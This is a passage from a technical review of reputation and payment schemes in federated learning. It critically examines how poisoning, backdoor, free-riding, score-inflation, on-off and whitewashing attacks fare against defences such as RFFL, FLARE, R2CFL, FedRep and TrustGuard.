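| False labels | 11 | 90.9 | 96.3 | 19.2 | 9.1 | 8.2 | 93.5 |
| Multiplied by −100 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50–66 | 10–48 | 92–94 |
| Multiplied by −100 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 9 | 93 | 92–94 |
| Reciprocals | 2 | 9 | 17 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 92–94 |
| Reciprocals | 11 | 9 | 18 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 92–94 |
| Free-riding | 2 | 97 | 57–64 | 10–11 | 9 | 1 | 91–94 |
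| Free-riding | 11 | 97 | 41–52 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 92–94 |

A fourth kind of attacker randomised the signs of its update. With 11 of them, FedAvg reached 96%, Multi-Krum 94–96% and RFFL 91–94%.

RFFL was the only method that worked against every attack, but there are reasons to doubt that reputation was responsible. Participants who trained alone averaged 91% on similar data. RFFL's participants keep their own models, so one that is removed, or that receives nothing useful from the others, should still reach about that level. Plain averaging (FedAvg) did better than RFFL against free-riders and against two participants with false labels. With 11 false labellers, FedAvg misclassified 48.6% of the 1s as 7s, while Multi-Krum misclassified none. RFFL's honest participants also did well here, but follow-up tests suggest this was because RFFL had expelled them.

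Because RFFL scales every update to the same length, multiplying an update by −100 has the same effect as reversing its direction. In the example with five values, the scaling would turn −10 into −1 and raise the mean from −1.2 to 0.6, even without reputations. Xu and Lyu didn't test the scaling on its own.

The baselines look unusually weak. The median often scored about 1% on ten digits, where random guessing would score about 10%. It also did much better against 11 attackers that multiplied their updates by −100 than against two, although its guarantee covers only two. Xu and Lyu attribute Multi-Krum's failure against this attack to its use of the mean. But the rule Blanchard and colleagues proposed compares each update with its nearest neighbours instead, and it should easily reject two enormous updates when ten honest ones lie close together. The test may have used a weaker version of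 the rule.

### Attacks designed to pass

None of these attackers adapted its update to the defence. *XFED* (2026) distinguishes attacks that don't depend on knowing the server's aggregation rule from attacks designed for a particular rule. All the attacks on RFFL are crude examples of the first kind.

Robust rules have since faced much stronger tests. *Bypassing Krum* (August 2026) describes an attack that optimises a poisoned update's position among the other updates so that Krum is likely to select it. The attack planted backdoors more successfully and more reliably under Krum, while the model remained useful. Under Multi-Krum, it got more malicious updates into the average.

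An attacker may not need to know the rule. In *Stealth by Conformity* (2025), the attacker watches for signs of whether the server used its last update. If the update seems to have been rejected, the attacker puts more effort into camouflaging the next one, and if it seems to have been accepted, more into doing damage. Across nine robust aggregation defences and two datasets, this raised the attack's success rate by an average of 47.07%.

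Researchers have tested reputation schemes against fewer attacks of this kind. The best test so far is by Younesi and colleagues. Their scheme, FLARE, combines the direction of a participant's updates, their statistical distance from other participants' updates, and the participant's attendance and response times. The experiments used 100 participants with non-IID data over 200 rounds. Some attackers alternated between good and bad behaviour. Others used an attack called A Little Is Enough (ALIE), in which colluding participants estimate the average and spread of honest updates and send harmful values within the normal range. In a third attack, statistical mimicry, participants added a small, persistent drift to otherwise honest updates.

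The table gives F1 scores for identifying attackers. F1 combines the share of attackers caught with the share of accusations that were correct, and a perfect score is 1.

| Attack | MNIST | SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating behaviour | 0.916 | 0.889 | 0.787 |
| Statistical mimicry | 0.826 | 0.511 | 0.710 |
| ALIE | 0.863 | 0.226 | 0.293 |

FLARE's memory helped against participants whose behaviour changed visibly, but did little against ALIE on the two harder datasets. On CIFAR-10, the model's loss rose from 1.49 without an attack to 3.85 under ALIE. If this is the usual cross-entropy loss, that is worse than the 2.30 a model would score by assigning equal probability to all ten classes. The F1 scores need some caution, because a later table in the paper lists the same ALIE figures as accuracies.

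FLARE also limits every update to the median length. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, where 30% of participants sent random noise, the full system reached 85.1% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 80.0% without the gradual loss and recovery of reputation, and to 81.1% without the length limit, so these two features seem to have helped by similar amounts. Oddly, accuracy also fell when Younesi and colleagues removed the privacy noise, even though removing it should have made both training and detection easier.

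### A reputation built on a filter

*Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, published in August 2026, combines reputation with a robust filter. Its system, R2CFL, first replaces each update with a weighted average of itself and its $k$ nearest neighbours. The weight of neighbour $j$ is

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1-\gamma_t}{k+1} + \gamma_t\,\frac{L_j}{\sum_l L_l}$$

where $L_j$ is that neighbour's reputation and the sum covers the participant and its neighbours. The value $\gamma_t$ starts near zero and grows, so reputation has little influence until there is some evidence behind it. Multi-Krum then selects from the averaged updates. Participants gain reputation when Multi-Krum accepts them and when their updates lie close to the others.

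The main tests had 20 participants, six of them malicious. One attack optimised the direction of a poisoned update while keeping it inconspicuous. The other two, Neurotoxin and A3FL, planted backdoors. Neurotoxin uses parameters that honest training rarely changes much, and A3FL also optimises the trigger. The next table gives the share of malicious participants the system rejected, followed by the share of honest ones, on CIFAR-10 with non-IID data.

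| Attack | Multi-Krum | Neighbour averaging and Multi-Krum | The same with reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | 99.0% / 25.3% | 98.7% / 24.3% | 99.0% / 24.3% |
| A3FL | 98.4% / 25.3% | 98.4% / 24.3% | 98.4% / 24.3% |
| Optimised poisoning | 99.8% / 14.4% | 99.7% / 0.1% | 99.8% / 0.1% |

Reputation made almost no difference. The large improvement under optimised poisoning came with neighbour averaging, and even that comparison may not be fair. The paper states that Multi-Krum accepts 13 of the 20 updates in each case, which means it rejects seven. With only six attackers, it must reject at least one of the 14 honest participants (7%) every round, so a false-rejection rate of 0.1% is impossible. The version with neighbour averaging may have accepted more than 13 updates.

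Larger groups made detection harder. With 100 participants, the system caught 86% of attackers with reputation and 85% without it. Giving reputation more influence also reduced detection. On a traffic-sign dataset, the system caught 96–97% of attackers at the two lower settings for reputation and 91–92% at the highest.

The paper also reports a much higher reputation for honest participants (0.81) than for malicious ones (0.08) in the CIFAR-10 test with A3FL and non-IID data. These reputations came from a separate simulation, which accepted or rejected updates at random, using the filter's measured error rates. Over many rounds, the average gap in reputation should therefore be close to the difference between the filter's rejection rates for malicious and honest participants. That difference is 0.74, and the reported gap is 0.73. The reputations reflect the filter's accuracy but add no new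 evidence about who is malicious. When the simulation used DeepSight, a filter that caught no attackers, malicious participants ended with a reputation of 0.76.

### Reputation with a public test set

OpenCLAW-Nexus, which Jia and colleagues published in May 2026, weights updates by reputation instead of looking for outliers. It bases that reputation on tests with 5,000 public images. Each round, 100 of the 200 training computers took part, and a fifth of the trainers were malicious.

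When attackers reversed their updates, Jia and colleagues' system reached 72.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10. FLTrust, a robust method in which a central server compares updates with one it computes from its own trusted data, reached 73.1%. BALANCE, a decentralised method in which participants accept only updates similar to their own, reached 71.4%. Jia and colleagues describe their advantage over BALANCE as modest and don't claim that it is statistically significant, since the figures come from single runs. Their system had a larger advantage over Krum under the ALIE attack, reaching 67.3% against Krum's 58.4%.

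Krum is a weak comparison here. Every participant adds random noise during training to protect its data, and averaging 100 updates removes much of that noise. Krum returns a single update with all its noise, so some of the nine-point difference may come from the noise rather than from malicious participants. Multi-Krum, which averages several updates, would have been a fairer choice. The third test used backdoors but measured only accuracy on ordinary images, which a good backdoor leaves unchanged.

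For roughly the first 50 of 100 rounds, before the reputations separate, the system relies on a vote to keep out a badly damaged model. The vote also acts as a filter from the first round, because computers holding at least 67% of the voting reputation must approve each new version.

Reputation was more useful for limiting the votes of false identities. Jia and colleagues added 300 of them to a network of 1,000 honest computers. The network made the right decision about a proposed model 84.2% of the time with reputation-weighted votes, 62.8% when new identities had to solve a computing puzzle, and 47.6% when votes depended on a fixed token stake. A newcomer starts with a reputation of 0.5 and an established honest computer has at least 0.85, so the false identities would hold at most 15% of the total reputation although they make up 23% of the network. New identities must also wait before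 they can take part in the most important votes.

The attackers in these experiments were malicious from the start. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a participant could build a good reputation before attacking, but they didn't test this.

### A claim of 60%

FedRep, the system proposed in *A Reputation-Aware Defense Framework for Strategic Behaviors in Federated Learning* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2025), defends against participants that want to save effort. The paper explicitly excludes Byzantine attacks, so its claim that FedRep works with 60% dishonest participants doesn't show an improvement over robust aggregation rules, most of which fail once attackers are in the majority.

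The simulated participants behaved badly in four ways. Some completed only 20% of the local training steps, and some skipped half of the rounds at random. Others trained honestly for the first 30% of the rounds and then became lazy. The rest formed groups of three to five that were lazy together. A lazy update usually still points in a useful direction, so a majority of such participants slows training but doesn't reverse it.

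FedRep scores each participant on how well its update matches the combined direction, how often it takes part and how steady its update sizes are. A moving average of these scores becomes the participant's reputation, which determines the weight of its update and part of its payment. With 40% strategic participants on CIFAR-10, FedRep reached 77.1% accuracy, compared with 73.8% for FedTrust, an earlier reputation scheme, 70.2% for Krum and 68.4% for FedAvg. With 60%, FedRep again reached 77.1%, while FedTrust fell to 70.2%. It would be surprising if the increase had no effect on FedRep, and the paper doesn't explain the identical results.

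The payment in each round is $\eta\,r\,\alpha$, where $r$ is the participant's reputation, $\alpha$ is the match between its update and the combined direction, and $\eta$ sets the overall level. The paper concludes that honest work pays if

$$\eta > \frac{\epsilon}{\Delta r\;\alpha}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the cost that a lazy participant saves and $\Delta r$ is the reputation it loses. If laziness saves 1 token, $\alpha$ is 0.8 and the loss of reputation is 0.5, $\eta$ must be more than 2.5. However, FedRep keeps 90% of the old reputation each round. A lazy round that scores 0.5 lower than an honest one immediately costs only 0.05, and a participant about to leave would then need an $\eta$ above 25 to stay honest. One that stays for many rounds eventually loses about ten times as much, because the lower score also reduces its later payments. The simulated participants followed fixed scripts,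 so the experiments didn't test whether payments made anyone work harder.

### What memory and payment add

*Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025) points out that standard robust rules are memoryless, so they judge each update only against the others in the same round. A reputation can combine weak evidence from many rounds. Suppose a filter accepts 80% of updates from an honest participant and 65% from an attacker. A single decision does very little to distinguish them. After 100 rounds, the expected numbers of accepted updates are 80 and 65, with standard deviations below 5, so the two records are fairly easy to tell apart.

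This works only if the filter rejects attackers more often than honest participants. An attacker whose updates pass 80% of the time will build the same record as an honest participant whose updates pass equally often, however long the server waits. An attacker that optimises its updates to pass could build a better record than an honest clinic whose updates are often rejected because its data are unusual. The reputation scheme would then gradually shift influence from the clinic to the attacker. The results for FLARE under ALIE and for R2CFL suggest that reputation can't make up for a filter that misses an attack. Most reputation schemes have not yet been tested against the strongest attacks on filters.

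Payment addresses lazy participation, which robust aggregation does little to prevent. A filter is unlikely to reject a lazy update close to the average, and it gives participants no incentive to do more work. Payments could also cover honest participants' costs and deter some rational attackers, but none of the experiments in this comparison measured either effect. RFFL rewards participants with better models, OpenCLAW-Nexus has no payment scheme, and R2CFL allows for rewards and deposits but didn't test them.

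A payment scheme also repeats the filter's mistakes. If R2CFL confiscated a deposit after every rejection, its results for A3FL on CIFAR-10 imply that an attacker would lose its deposit in about 98 of 100 rounds and an honest participant in about 24. Under the condition Qazi derived, a penalty at those rates deters an attack only if the attacker's gain is below 74% of what it stands to lose. If the attacker learned to pass the filter as often as an honest participant, that figure would fall to zero.

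## Can a participant earn a high score without useful work?

A free-rider can earn a high score without training by building its update from past versions of the shared model, which every participant receives.

### Copying the last update

The simplest method for a free-rider is to submit the difference between the last two versions of the shared model. Suppose a model has two parameters, both approaching zero. The first goes from 10 to 5 to 2.5, and the second from 10 to 9 to 8.1, so the last round reduced them by 2.5 and 0.9. If the pattern continues, the next round will reduce them by 1.25 and 0.81. A free-rider that resubmits the last reduction gets a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the next one. This is higher than the 0.45 scored by the clinic with unusual data in the earlier three-participant example, even though the clinic trained honestly.

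Copied updates are a serious problem for RFFL, which relies on cosine scores. In Xu and Lyu's tests of RFFL, the free-riders sent random numbers, which are much easier to catch than copied updates. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) cites earlier work that found RFFL ineffective against copying.

A participant can also pad its dataset with copies. Ukaye and colleagues simulated a free-rider that duplicated a very small dataset until it was as large as the average one, which would inflate any score based on data size. Using their entropy score, they identified this free-rider among five participants with high accuracy in the middle and later stages of training. The score was less reliable early on and sometimes flagged honest participants. The free-rider did not try to evade detection.

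### Predicting the next update

Xu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *ACE*, introduced what they describe as the first attack designed to raise a participant's contribution score by manipulating its update. The attacker predicts the next shared update and submits the prediction as its own:

$$\hat g_t = g_{t-1} + H_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

$w_t$ is the current shared model, $g_{t-1}$ is the amount the server subtracted from the parameters in the last round, and $H_t$ measures how quickly the updates change as the parameters move. In the example above, the first parameter's update fell from 5 to 2.5 while the parameter moved by 5, so the rate is 0.5. The parameter has since moved by 2.5, so the attacker predicts $2.5 - 0.5 \times 2.5 = 1.25$. The same calculation gives 0.81 for the second parameter, and the prediction is exact.

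Real training is less regular. For a model with a million parameters, $H_t$ would also have a trillion entries, so the attacker uses a standard approximation (L-BFGS) that needs only the last few versions of the model. If the predicted correction is larger than the last update, the attacker instead submits a copy of the last update with a little noise. The attacker never has to train, and doesn't need the server's validation data or anyone else's updates.

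Most of the experiments had ten participants and ran for 60 rounds on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. Xu and colleagues tested five scoring methods and made the attacker the participant that had scored lowest when everyone was honest. The table shows the attacker's share of the total score on CIFAR-10 when participants held different amounts of data.

| Scoring method | Participants | Share when honest | Share with ACE | Rank with ACE |
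|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value (validation loss) | 10 | −2.4% | 13.7% | 2nd |
| Leave-one-out (validation loss) | 10 | −13.6% | 17.4% | 2nd |
| Validation accuracy alone (CFFL) | 10 | 8.6% | 10.6% | 2nd |
| Validation accuracy alone (CFFL) | 50 | 1.6% | 2.4% | 1st |
| Cosine similarity (RFFL) | 10 | 4.5% | 19.6% | 1st |
| Cosine similarity (RFFL) | 50 | 0.7% | 6.4% | 1st |

The attacker rose from last place to first in 14 of 18 tests on CIFAR-10, which used CFFL or RFFL with 10, 20 or 50 participants. Under CFFL, the change in rank exaggerates the gain because all the scores are close together. With ten participants and equal amounts of similar data, the attacker rose from last to first under CFFL by increasing its share from 9.9% to 10.5%. That increase would matter a lot in a scheme like FedToken, which accepts only the highest-ranked updates, but very little in one that pays in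 proportion to the scores. Under RFFL, the attacker would gain in both kinds of scheme.

Predicting the next update helps an attacker most against tests on validation data. On Tiny-ImageNet with CFFL, when participants held different numbers of classes, prediction moved the attacker from last place to second, while copying the previous update left it last. Under RFFL, some simpler attacks raised the attacker's rank as much as ACE did. The attack was somewhat weaker when the server picked only half the participants in each round, because the next update was harder to predict.

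The ACE attack was between 7 and 271 times faster than honest training across all datasets and scoring methods. The difference was largest on CIFAR-10, where each prediction took 0.004 seconds and honest training took 1.10 seconds.

Xu and colleagues report that the final model's accuracy stayed within 1% of the best result, but their figures show it 1.4 points lower than without an attack in one case and up to 3.8 points higher in several others. The attacker had the least useful data, so replacing its honest update with a forecast of the other participants' updates could improve the model. Repeating the recent direction of training also resembles momentum, a standard technique for speeding up training.

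### Why detectors miss the prediction

Xu and colleagues tested five detectors, including versions of Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and FoolsGold. They told each detector how many attackers there were (one in ten) and measured how well it identified them. Random guessing had an F1 score of 0.100, and no detector scored above 0.027. Multi-Krum scored 0.017, equivalent to catching the attacker in one round out of 60.

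Most of these detectors look for updates that lie far from the others. A good prediction lies closer to the average than honest updates do, because honest updates vary with each participant's data. The detectors were therefore more likely to flag honest participants than the attacker, and did worse than chance. FoolsGold looks for updates that are too similar, but a single attacker has no other attacker's update to match. The test doesn't show whether FoolsGold would detect several participants submitting the same prediction.

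Adding a stake would make the problem worse. Multi-Krum flagged one participant per round, so over 60 rounds it flagged the attacker once and honest participants 59 times. It flagged the average honest participant in 11% of rounds and the attacker in less than 2%. No penalty based on such a detector can deter the attack under the condition Qazi derived, because cheating lowers a participant's risk of losing its stake.

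### Does scaling up an update raise its score?

Xu and colleagues also prove that an attacker can raise its cosine score by multiplying its update by a number $c$ greater than one. If the server adds up the raw updates and gives the attacker's update $\hat g_i$ a weight of $\alpha_i$, the aggregate changes from $g$ to

$$g' = g + (c-1)\,\alpha_i\,\hat g_i$$

The extra term points in the attacker's direction, so the aggregate moves towards the attacker. In the earlier example, two participants sent (1, 0) and scored 0.89, and the third sent (0, 1) and scored 0.45. If the third sends (0, 4) instead, the aggregate points along (2, 4), so the third scores 0.89 and the other two score 0.45. A second result shows that a large enough $c$ lets the attacker overtake any chosen rival. In this example, the attacker overtakes the other two when $c$ is greater than 2.

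The proof fails if the server first scales every update to the same length, because $c$ then cancels out. RFFL does this in Xu and Lyu's original description, and Xu and colleagues say that the scoring in GDR, another of the five methods they tested, does too. In their RFFL experiments, however, the attacker's share rose from 19.2% to 20.7% as $c$ increased from 1 to 2.5, so they probably tested a version without this step. Scaling the updates to the same length should remove this extra gain, but it would do little about the main attack, which doubled the attacker's share from 9.6% to 19.2% with $c=1$.

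### Training on the test data

An attacker with more information can target the scoring test directly. *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker has some or all of the server's validation data and sees the honest updates before sending its own. This could happen if the attacker runs the server or intercepts its traffic. Pejo and colleagues describe ACE as an attack on simple cosine scores, although Xu and colleagues also tested it against Shapley and leave-one-out scores.

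In the first attack, Self Improvement, the attacker trains on the validation data, so its update does well on exactly the examples that determine its score. In the second, Targeted Decrease, it looks for the update $\omega_a$ that most reduces a rival's score $\phi(k)$:

$$\min_{\omega_a}\;\bigl[\phi(k) + \gamma\,\|\omega_a\|^2\bigr] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \bigl(f(\omega)-f(\hat\omega)\bigr)^2 < \varepsilon$$

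The second term keeps the update small, and the constraint keeps the shared model's loss, $f(\omega)$, close to what it would be without the attacker, $f(\hat\omega)$. Targeted Decrease worked with 1–3% of the validation data, while Self Improvement needed all of it.

Pejo and colleagues tested the attacks with five participants, using census records and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. The table shows how much the attacker's score changed under Self Improvement and how much the rival's changed under Targeted Decrease. Each figure is the average size of the change relative to the original score when the attack ran in all the tested rounds.

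| Attack | Dataset | Scoring method | Similar data | Different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self Improvement | Census | Leave-one-out | 2,120% | 3,862% |
| Self Improvement | Census | GTG-Shapley | 236% | 39% |
| Targeted Decrease | Census | Leave-one-out | 5% | 263% |
| Targeted Decrease | Census | GTG-Shapley | 2% | 1% |
| Targeted Decrease | Fashion-MNIST | Leave-one-out | 174% | 63% |
| Targeted Decrease | Fashion-MNIST | GTG-Shapley | 965% | 36% |

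Leave-one-out scores are often close to zero, which inflates the percentages. With similar census data, the 2,120% increase was only 0.0037 in absolute terms. The 965% figure is also very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1,160%. Still, Self Improvement raised the attacker's score significantly in nearly every test. Targeted Decrease was less consistent and had no clear effect on leave-one-out scores when participants held similar census records.

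Targeted Decrease also lowered the attacker's own score more than the rival's, so it makes sense only for an attacker who benefits in some other way when the rival's score falls. Repeating it eventually damages the model, and the server can detect it by monitoring the model's loss.

Self Improvement produces no such warning sign, because it lowers the validation loss. A server can make the attack harder by keeping its validation data secret, but blockchain systems often test updates on public data so that anyone can check the result. This also gives participants the data they need for the attack.

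### Accurate models and wrong payments

Pejo and colleagues ask whether Self Improvement should count as an attack, since the attacker submits a better update by the agreed measure and arguably deserves its higher score. The argument is fair if the server wants only a low validation loss. But a model can do well on examples it has trained on and still do badly on new ones, and schemes usually pay participants for what their own data add.

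A scheme can therefore protect the model's accuracy and still pay the wrong people. Suppose a server divides 10,000 tokens among the 50 participants in the table above, in proportion to their RFFL scores. The participant with the least useful data would earn about 70 tokens for honest work and 640 for submitting predictions. The extra 570 tokens would come out of the other participants' payments. In the corresponding test with ten participants, the model's accuracy was 71.0% without the attack and 70.9% with it, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would have no reason to investigate. Most tests of reputation and payment schemes measure accuracy under attack, which can't show this failure.

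The model may not remain accurate if the attack spreads. Xu and colleagues tested groups in which up to 30% of participants were attackers, so most updates still came from real data. If submitting predictions earns more than training and takes almost no effort, other rational participants have a reason to switch. Once everyone submits predictions, the updates contain no new information from anyone's data.

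### Cheating when the server asks for retraining

Some servers score data by having participants retrain the model on different subsets of it. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows how a participant can exploit this. Each participant divides its dataset into blocks, such as records from different regions, and the server scores each block.

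Suppose the full model has an accuracy of 90%, and retraining without one of a hospital's blocks gives 88%, so that block's leave-one-out score is two points. The hospital still supplies its other blocks for the retraining. If it corrupts those blocks and accuracy falls to 50%, the missing block appears to be worth 40 points. The full model is unaffected because it was trained earlier.

The attack works on Shapley values too. A participant gains from a better result for a group of blocks if it holds a larger share of that group than of all blocks, and from a worse result if it holds a smaller share. If three participants hold four blocks each, each holds one third of all blocks. In a group with two of its own blocks and one other, a participant holds two thirds, so it can secretly add more of its data to improve the result. In a group with one of its own blocks and five others, it holds one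 sixth, so it can corrupt its data to worsen the result.

In 90 runs with three participants who predicted apartment rents, the attack raised the attacker's Shapley value by 139% and cut the others' combined value by 70%. It raised the leave-one-out value, which started near zero, by 53,265%, or about 530-fold. The paper's introduction overstates this increase as four orders of magnitude. When the server used the attacked Shapley values to choose the two best blocks for training a later model, accuracy fell from 89.9% to 83.5%.

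The remedy, Truth-Shapley, first calculates a Shapley value for each participant, with each participant's dataset either entirely in a group or entirely out of it. A better result from any group that includes a participant can only raise that participant's value, so the participant never gains from corrupting its data. A second Shapley calculation divides each participant's value among its blocks.

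Zheng and colleagues prove that honest reporting maximises a participant's expected value if the participant believes that its real dataset produces the best model. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail for a participant that also wants to poison the model. In their tests, the attack had no effect on Truth-Shapley. The simulated attacker changed its data only where the formula rewarded a change, which never happened under Truth-Shapley, so the result confirms the algebra but isn't independent evidence.

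The number of retrained models grows as $2^{N+M}$, where $N$ is the number of participants and $M$ is the largest number of blocks any of them holds. Three participants with four blocks each require 128 models. With 20 participants, the number rises to about 17 million, so a large system would need approximations. GTG-Shapley avoids this attack because it doesn't require anyone to retrain a model. Neither method addresses ACE, in which the attacker cheats during the original training.

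### When participants score one another

Without a server, participants have to report how much their neighbours helped them, and they can lie. Anada, Kaneko and colleagues (2025), in *TRIP-Shapley*, studied this problem in networks where neighbours exchange models directly. Each participant sends its neighbours two models, one from before its latest training and one from after. The neighbours test both on a shared set of images to estimate how much the training helped, and report the scores to a coordinator that never sees the models. The coordinator updates the totals:

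$$\Phi^{(t+1)} = W^{(t)}\,\Phi^{(t)} + \Psi^{(t)}$$

Row $i$ of $\Phi$ lists how much each participant has contributed to participant $i$'s model, $W$ contains the weights neighbours use to average their models, and $\Psi$ contains the new scores. Credit therefore spreads through the network in the same proportions as the models.

A participant can report a higher score for itself. It can also damage the "before" model it sends. If training improved accuracy from 60% to 62%, but the damaged model scores 30%, the improvement appears to be 32 points instead of 2.

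Against false scores, the coordinator looks for the set of true scores $v$ that best explains all the reports $p$, assuming that few of them are false:

$$\min_{v,\gamma}\;\|p - Av - \gamma\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\gamma\|_1$$

The matrix $A$ matches each report to the participant it describes, $\gamma$ is the false part of each report, and the last term keeps most entries of $\gamma$ at zero. The coordinator replaces any participant's set of scores that differs too much from this estimate. To guard against damaged models, neighbours replace any "before" model that is less accurate than their own.

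Anada and colleagues tested both attacks with 25 participants and divided the attackers' total score by what they would have earned honestly. With similar data, this ratio reached 4.02 without defences and stayed below 2.22 with them. It reached 8.13 under DICE, an older scoring method unrelated to the validation system of the same name. With non-IID data and no defences, the ratio rose as high as 158.9. The defences greatly reduced it, in one test to 0.59, so the attackers in that test would have earned more by being honest.

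The defences still left some attackers with about twice the score they deserved. When three, five or seven attackers worked together, the coordinator caught all of them but also replaced the scores reported by six or seven honest participants per round, about a third of all honest participants. In a non-IID test without attackers, neighbours flagged 62.1% of the "before" models.

These results come from single runs against attackers that didn't adapt to the defences. The method also needs an honest coordinator and an honest majority in every neighbourhood, and the study excludes Sybil attacks. Every participant holds the shared test images, so someone could train on them, as in Self Improvement. The defences target false reports and damaged models, so they would probably miss this.

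### Newer defences

Detection becomes harder as training progresses. Che, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Secure-CHG* that all updates shrink as the model converges, so the distances between honest and malicious ones shrink too. In their test, with 20% of participants relabelling cats as dogs, Multi-Krum stopped working after about 20 rounds, and the attack succeeded 42% of the time on average over the next 30. Fixed score thresholds can fail too. In a test in *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (2026), random noise often passed one in the late rounds.

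Che and colleagues also warn of "incentive theft" late in training, in which participants manipulate their scores while barely affecting the model. Their defence combines each update with the loss on the participant's own data, since poisoned data should remain hard to fit. It halved the success of backdoor attacks compared with the trimmed mean, and reduced it by slightly more than half compared with Krum. But participants calculate and report this loss themselves, so a free-rider that invents its update could also invent a plausible loss. The main tests covered backdoors and false labels, so they don't show how well the defence prevents inflated scores.

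Nakamura targets copied updates more directly. Participants upload a table showing how often each parameter in one layer changed by more than the average during local training. A free-rider that copied its update has no training steps to count, so it must invent the table. The server uses past versions of the shared model to simulate the tables that copying would produce, and checks whether any participant's table resembles them. It also compares the participants' tables with one another.

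An older defence added up these tables over all rounds, so a participant could train honestly for two rounds and then start copying. Against that strategy, the defence's F1 score on MNIST was about 0.2. The new method works round by round and scored at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 settings across four datasets and five attacks. It assumes that fewer than half of the participants are free-riders.

ACE was not one of the five attacks. The server has the same past models as an ACE attacker, so it could in principle calculate the same prediction and look for matching updates. The attacker could respond by adding noise or using a different prediction method. An honest update may also come close to the prediction when training runs smoothly.

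## Can participants game the reputation record itself?

A reputation can mislead even if every score behind it is accurate. Participants choose when to cheat, which tasks to take and which name to use, and they can lie when they rate one another. These problems are older than federated learning. Sun, Han and colleagues (*A trust evaluation framework in distributed networks*, 2006) simulated attacks on trust ratings among devices that relay one another's messages. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru (2009) surveyed attacks on reputation systems in peer-to-peer networks and the defences against them.

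### Building up trust before an attack

A participant can behave well until its reputation is high and then attack. Under the beta reputation rule without forgetting, a participant with 100 good rounds has a reputation of 0.99, which takes 100 bad rounds to fall to 0.5. With a forgetting factor of 0.95, the same fall takes only 14 rounds. But forgetting also lets a participant with a reputation near zero climb back above 0.5 in 14 good rounds.

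An attacker gains from behaving well before sending bad updates only where a good record brings more influence or money. A filter without memory gives no credit for past behaviour, so waiting doesn't help the attacker there, although Younesi and colleagues argue that such filters are vulnerable to this attack.

*Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* tested a backdoor attack that began in round 0, 30 or 60. Multi-Krum and the two versions with neighbour averaging caught 98–99% of the attackers regardless of when the attack began. The share of honest participants that Multi-Krum rejected rose from 7% to 26% as the attack began later, which the paper attributes to attackers blending in. A simpler explanation is that Multi-Krum rejects seven of the 20 updates even when nobody is attacking. Sixty rounds at that 35% rejection rate, followed by 40 rounds under attack at 7%, would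 average about 24%.

### Alternating good and bad rounds

An attacker can also alternate between good and bad updates, which is called an on-off attack. Suppose a scheme calculates reputation each round as 95% of the old reputation plus 5% of the latest update's score, which is 1 for a good update and 0 for a bad one. A participant that alternates between the two can keep a reputation of about 0.5 indefinitely, above an entry threshold of 0.40.

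Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu (2005), in *TrustGuard*, designed a reputation that falls faster than it rises. It combines the current score $R$ with an average of past scores $H$:

$$TV = \alpha R + \beta H + \gamma\,(R-H)$$

The weight $\gamma$ is larger when behaviour gets worse than when it improves. In one test, $\alpha$ was 0.2, $\beta$ was 0.8, and $\gamma$ was 0.2 for a decline and 0.05 for an improvement. With these values, if a participant with a perfect history turns bad, its reputation drops at once from 1 to 0.6, while if one with the worst possible history turns good, its reputation rises only from 0 to 0.25.

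Srivatsa and colleagues measured the effort an attack required as the average amount by which the attacker's behaviour was better than its reputation. When the attacker switched between good and bad behaviour every ten intervals, a memory of 15 intervals made the attack require 4.8 times as much effort as a memory of five. The attacker did best by switching at exactly the length of the memory, because each bad spell then dropped out of the record in time for the next. To extend the memory without much extra storage, the researchers stored averages over periods that doubled in length, so that eight numbers covered about 256 intervals.

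They also tried giving bad intervals more weight in the history, which is harder on newcomers. If each past score is weighted by its inverse, an honest participant averages 0.45 after scores of 0.9 and 0.3, but 0.75 after nine scores of 0.9 and one of 0.3.

Discounting old evidence creates a different problem for participants that join rarely, because a single failure lowers their reputation more. If the evidence shrinks by 5% every round, a participant that joins one round in ten never has more than about 2.5 rounds' worth of evidence. One failure can lower its reputation from 1 to 0.6, compared with 0.95 for a participant that joins every round. The reputation of a newcomer with an unreliable connection could therefore remain uncertain for as long as it takes part.

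### Returning under a new name

A participant with a bad reputation may rejoin under a new name, an attack known as whitewashing. In the scheme described in *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), every participant starts with the maximum reputation of 1, and the server multiplies it by a penalty factor after each bad round. If that factor were 0.8, three bad rounds would lower the reputation to 0.51, and rejoining would restore it to 1.

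Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, showed that this problem can't be solved without some loss. In their model, players are paired at random each period, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two cheats earn nothing. When a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Each period, newcomers replace the fraction $\alpha$ of players who leave. If players can't change their names, nearly everyone can cooperate and earn close to 1 per period.

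If new names are free and players occasionally make mistakes, established players have to treat newcomers badly enough to make starting again unattractive. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population, no equilibrium can do substantially better than an average payoff of

$$1-\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}$$

With 10% of players leaving each period, this is 0.947. The loss is only about 5%, but newcomers bear it, including those who have never cheated.

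Federated learning systems that distrust newcomers usually give them a low starting reputation. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (2021) starts them at zero. In a simulation of 500 training rounds, a badly behaved participant that reformed did not reach the average reputation of good participants until about round 360. An honest newcomer, also starting at zero, would face a similarly slow climb, and a short training run could end before it had much influence or income.

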